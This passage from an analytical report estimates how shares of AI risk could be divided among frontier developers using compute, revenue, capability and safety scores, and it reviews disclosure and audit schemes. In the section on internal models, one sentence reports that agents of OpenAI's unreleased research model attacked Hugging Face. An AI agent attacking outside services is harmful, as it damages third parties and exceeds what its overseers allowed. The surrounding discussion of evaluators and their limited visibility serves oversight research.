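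| Meta | 1.00 million | | 150 or more (August) | 1.32 | Open (December 2025) |
| xAI | 0.62 million | | 150 or more (August) | 0.65 | Closed (December 2025) |
| DeepSeek | | | 150 or more (August) | 0.47 | Open (July 2026) |
| Z.ai | | | 150 or more (August) | 0.88 | Open (October 2026) |

The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates of all the computing power a developer uses for research, training and serving customers. An *H100 equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. For Google and Meta, Epoch tries to count only the chips that go to their frontier AI labs.

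Both revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A capability score of 150 matches GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute's safety scores run from 0 to 4.3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) classes Meta's flagship model as open, but that model was Llama 4, and Meta's newer models may differ.

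The table leaves out users. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, but calculating OpenAI's share would require weekly counts from its rivals that define a user the same way.

### Shares of compute

Only the compute column is complete enough to give shares, and only for five developers. Together they used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents.

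| Developer | Share of the five | Share if its own estimate is at the low or high end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 22–33% |
| Google | 26% | 18–36% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 15–26% |
| Meta | 16% | 11–24% |
| xAI | 10% | 9–11% |

The last column shows each developer's share with its own estimate at the low and high ends of Epoch's 90 per cent range and the other four developers at their central estimates. xAI's range is the narrowest because researchers know a lot about its Colossus data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026).

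DeepSeek and Z.ai are missing because Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers. Epoch believes these five had the most compute in 2025 and 2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). If so, neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai should have had much more than xAI's 0.62 million. Even if both matched xAI, each would have only about 8 per cent of the seven developers' compute, and OpenAI's share would fall from 28 to 24 per cent.

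The shares would be much smaller if the danger could come from anyone with enough chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and other companies make AI chips too. OpenAI therefore probably used no more than about 13 per cent of the world's AI compute.

### Where the orders agree and where they reverse

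Compute and safety scores rank the five American developers in nearly the same order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the most compute and the best safety scores, Meta is fourth on both, and xAI is fifth. Adjusting compute for safety therefore tends to lower the estimated shares of risk for developers at the top of the list and raise them for those at the bottom.

How far it moves depends on the rating. The next table shows how sensitive the order is. It again assumes, without proof, that each safety score equals the fraction of danger that a company's safeguards stop. The last column uses SaferAI's 2025 scores for written policies.

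| Developer | Compute alone | Adjusted by the safety index | Adjusted by written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 25% | 26% |
| Google | 26% | 25% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Meta | 16% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 10% | 16% | 11% |

Anthropic falls from third to last with one rating and ties with Meta for third with the other. OpenAI loses its lead over Google in both cases.

The order of OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on the column. OpenAI is ahead on compute, Anthropic is ahead on revenue, and they are level on capability. Anthropic's revenue lead is recent. OpenAI's revenue was more than $3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 as $1.2 billion.

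The missing figures matter most for misuse, where an attacker looks for the most useful model with weak safeguards. DeepSeek and Z.ai both have low safety scores, models at least as capable as GPT-5, and weights that anyone can download. Analysts can't calculate a share for either from compute or revenue, though they could account for much of the risk from attackers.

### How one error changes every share

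Suppose A's compute of 50 units could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, while B's 40 and C's 10 are exact. A's share then lies between 25/75 and 100/150:

| A's true compute | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 50 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 67% | 27% | 7% |

Because of uncertainty about A, B's share ranges from 27 to 53 per cent, even though B's compute is known exactly. If an insurance pool collected $1 billion, B's bill could be wrong by more than $130 million.

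If a developer's estimated share is *s* and its true figure is *k* times its estimated figure, its correct share is *ks* / (1 − *s* + *ks*). An error of a factor of two therefore changes the share by the most percentage points when a developer has about half the total. For C, the same error would give a range of only 5 to 18 per cent, though the top is still more than three times the bottom.

Rankings can be even more sensitive to error. A loses first place if its true compute is more than 20 per cent below the estimate. If each of the three figures could independently be wrong by a factor of two, A's share could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

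An error that multiplies every developer's figure by the same factor doesn't change their shares. Some of the errors in Epoch AI's estimates should therefore partly cancel. For example, Epoch AI uses some of the same assumptions about Nvidia chips for OpenAI and Anthropic. The main uncertainty for Google and Meta is how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses, and this doesn't cancel.

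### What outsiders know about compute

Developers and their cloud providers know how much compute the developers use, but among the frontier labs, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. It gave the capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch has to allow for rounding, estimate which chips OpenAI uses, and judge whether the power figure covers only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table, so the table's figure is probably fairly accurate.

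The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Epoch's main source is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute were also 42 per cent of OpenAI's, its share of the five's total compute would be 13 per cent instead of 19.

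Epoch suggests several reasons for the gap, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. It also has physical evidence for the higher figure. Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at two Amazon data-centre sites by the end of 2025, and it rented many other chips.

Some of the error comes from how a developer's compute is defined. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch estimates that including or excluding this compute could change the two developers' totals by 10 to 25 per cent. For comparison, OpenAI's central estimate is only 10 per cent above Google's.

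The figures are also a year old in a fast-growing industry. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, while Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If capacity grew at the same rates as spending, Anthropic would go from 68 to 91 per cent of OpenAI's compute in one year. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has also started renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, which shifts compute from one developer to another even though the chips stay in place.

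None of these figures gives the compute used to train a particular model. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of it for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The public therefore can't divide risk among developers according to the compute used in their final training runs, which is the version of the compute measure that best reflects what a model can do.

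### Revenue from a filing and from anonymous sources

Anthropic's revenue is now the best-documented input. In October 2026, the company published an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports its revenue for the first half of the year. Auditors must check the annual accounts in an S-1 but not the half-year ones, and a company can face legal action over false statements in either.

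OpenAI is still private, and its $10 billion figure comes from one unnamed person. Other reports disagree about its current rate of sales. *Scoop*, an Axios article from 29 September (Mills, 2026), put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The Axios figure for late September is therefore about 40 per cent higher than the EconoTimes figure.

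The quarterly revenue fits a rate of $50 billion a year better than $70 billion. A rate of $70 billion is about $5.8 billion a month. If OpenAI earned that in September, it earned only $4.2 billion in July and August together. That is about $2.1 billion a month, slightly less than its monthly average for the previous quarter, so all the growth would have come in September. A rate of $50 billion leaves about $2.9 billion each for July and August, which is much more plausible. The reports may also define recurring revenue differently.

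OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as revenue, and the cloud companies' cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its own 20 per cent share of comparable sales through Microsoft. Epoch estimates that such sales made up 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue from running its models. If that fraction still held and Anthropic had used OpenAI's old method, its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $14 billion instead of $17 billion, which is still more than OpenAI's.

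Since a new agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Customers who use the models through Microsoft therefore add to OpenAI's reach but not to its revenue. Google and Meta put AI into products funded by advertising, so it isn't clear which of their sales to count.

### Tests at their ceiling and models kept internal

Outsiders can test released models themselves, so capability is easier to check than compute. But a test stops distinguishing between the best models once they get nearly everything right. Suppose the true abilities of A, B and C are 200, 100 and 50 on some scale, giving them 57, 29 and 14 per cent of the total. If the test can't measure anything above 100, A and B both score 100 and the shares become 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

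Developers have this problem too. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before, partly because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models.

Public rankings also omit models that a developer keeps for its own staff. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Model 2, whose lead over Claude Mythos 5 varies between Anthropic's own tests. According to thezvi, Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 1.5 points on a general index, equal to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3, which was below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8.

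thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 mainly for internal work, which would explain the small gain on the general index. If so, a general index could badly understate the abilities that matter most for automated research.

The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. OpenAI's unreleased research model became widely known after its agents attacked Hugging Face. An analyst who counted only the internal models that companies disclosed would increase Anthropic's share partly because Anthropic was open about Model 2, and would miss any similar model a rival had not disclosed.

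### METR's test of a self-assessment

Developers could fill many of these gaps with their own risk assessments, since they can use information that isn't public. METR (2026) reviewed part of one such assessment, Anthropic's February report, with access to some unpublished material. That part rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating.

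Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR thought the answers gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

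METR also found a gap in the main argument. Anthropic hadn't considered that AI might greatly speed up AI research before being able to fully automate it, which could also contribute to the danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report, but by then its own tests had suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. A reader without METR's access would have had trouble telling whether the rating was right.

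This was one section of one company's report, so it can't give an error rate for self-assessments in general. Anthropic also gave the reviewers extra information, and companies that do so may have better assessments than those that don't. But the result weakens the case for calculating shares from companies' own ratings, especially as Anthropic later raised the sabotage rating it gave in that report. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't. METR did, however, review the report's section on automated research.

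### What disclosure would reveal

Several laws and voluntary schemes could make the inputs easier to observe. Each would reveal different information and give companies something different to manipulate:

| Scheme | What it could reveal | What a company could manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's training compute, to regulators | Which operations it counts |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments of risk, including from internal use, and serious incidents | How it words its assessments and how hard it looks for incidents |
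| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same information as in California | The same, plus any figure that sets its share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Whether a company's claims match its practice | What the auditor examines |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Whatever a company chooses to publish | Which easy questions it answers |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially all the inputs | What the evaluators can see |

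The EU's rules are the most useful for measuring compute. Providers must record a model's training compute in technical documents, which they don't have to publish but which the European Commission can request. A regulator could therefore calculate shares of training compute that the public couldn't. If it did, companies would have more reason to argue about what counts as training compute, or to move work from training to inference.

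California's law covers more of what companies do internally. The summaries that large developers send to the state include internal use, so a model like Model 2 should appear in them. But written risk assessments are much harder to compare across companies than a number of operations, and a developer can reduce its total of reported incidents by searching for them less. New York's law has the same weaknesses, though if its regulator split its costs among developers in proportion to their revenue or compute, it would need a consistent figure from every large developer the law covers.

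Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. An audit could check that a safeguard runs where the company thinks it does, which neither a compute figure nor a written assessment can do. But an auditor who examined only the systems on Anthropic's own list could easily have missed the contractor platforms that the company overlooked for eleven months.

Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which the Stanford research centre CRFM helps to run, scores developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect stricter indicators, but the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

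Wan and colleagues found that training compute and the use of models after release are among the subjects companies disclose least. AI21 Labs published the training compute of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights for anyone to download, but they scored only 32 and 26 for transparency because the weights reveal little about how the companies built the models.

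The index measures how much a company discloses, so a dangerous developer could score well. A company could also raise its score by answering the easier questions while keeping its compute secret. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, which suggests that the index partly measures effort.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for stronger duties, with risk reports at least every six months that would let readers follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic's own February report fell short of that standard. The proposed reports wouldn't cover models that a developer uses internally unless they were "substantially riskier" than those it releases. A company could argue that the reports needn't cover a model like Model 2, which Anthropic considers only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

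The framework would also require an independent evaluator to review each developer's latest risk report. The evaluator could publish its criticisms, but not confidential details such as a model's size or cost. Outsiders could then better judge whether to believe a company's risk rating, but the review would not help them calculate its share of training compute.

### Evaluators inside the company

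Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The voluntary accord, from September 2026, asks its signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) to have an outside party assess their safety practices and report to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord's commitments go little further than frontier companies had already promised.

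Embedded evaluators could see much that the other schemes miss, including unreleased models, disabled safeguards, and how a company changes its plans after a rival's launch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will keep its commitment to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do. The other steps in Amodei's plan for a slower pace would depend on the rest of the industry.

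A company could still choose a lenient evaluator or give a strict one little information. In its framework, Anthropic calls the first problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. That would be better than letting companies choose, but it would do less to improve evaluators' access to information, because they can't easily request records of a model they don't know exists.

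Even excellent evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't calculate either company's share without figures from every other developer. DeepSeek and Z.ai haven't signed the accord. A regulator could collect compute figures in confidence from the developers within its reach and publish only the shares, but exact shares would reveal the figures. If OpenAI has 28 per cent of the total and has already disclosed its own capacity, anyone can work out roughly what the others have. Publishing shares in broad bands would protect the companies better and, given the errors in the inputs, would lose little information.
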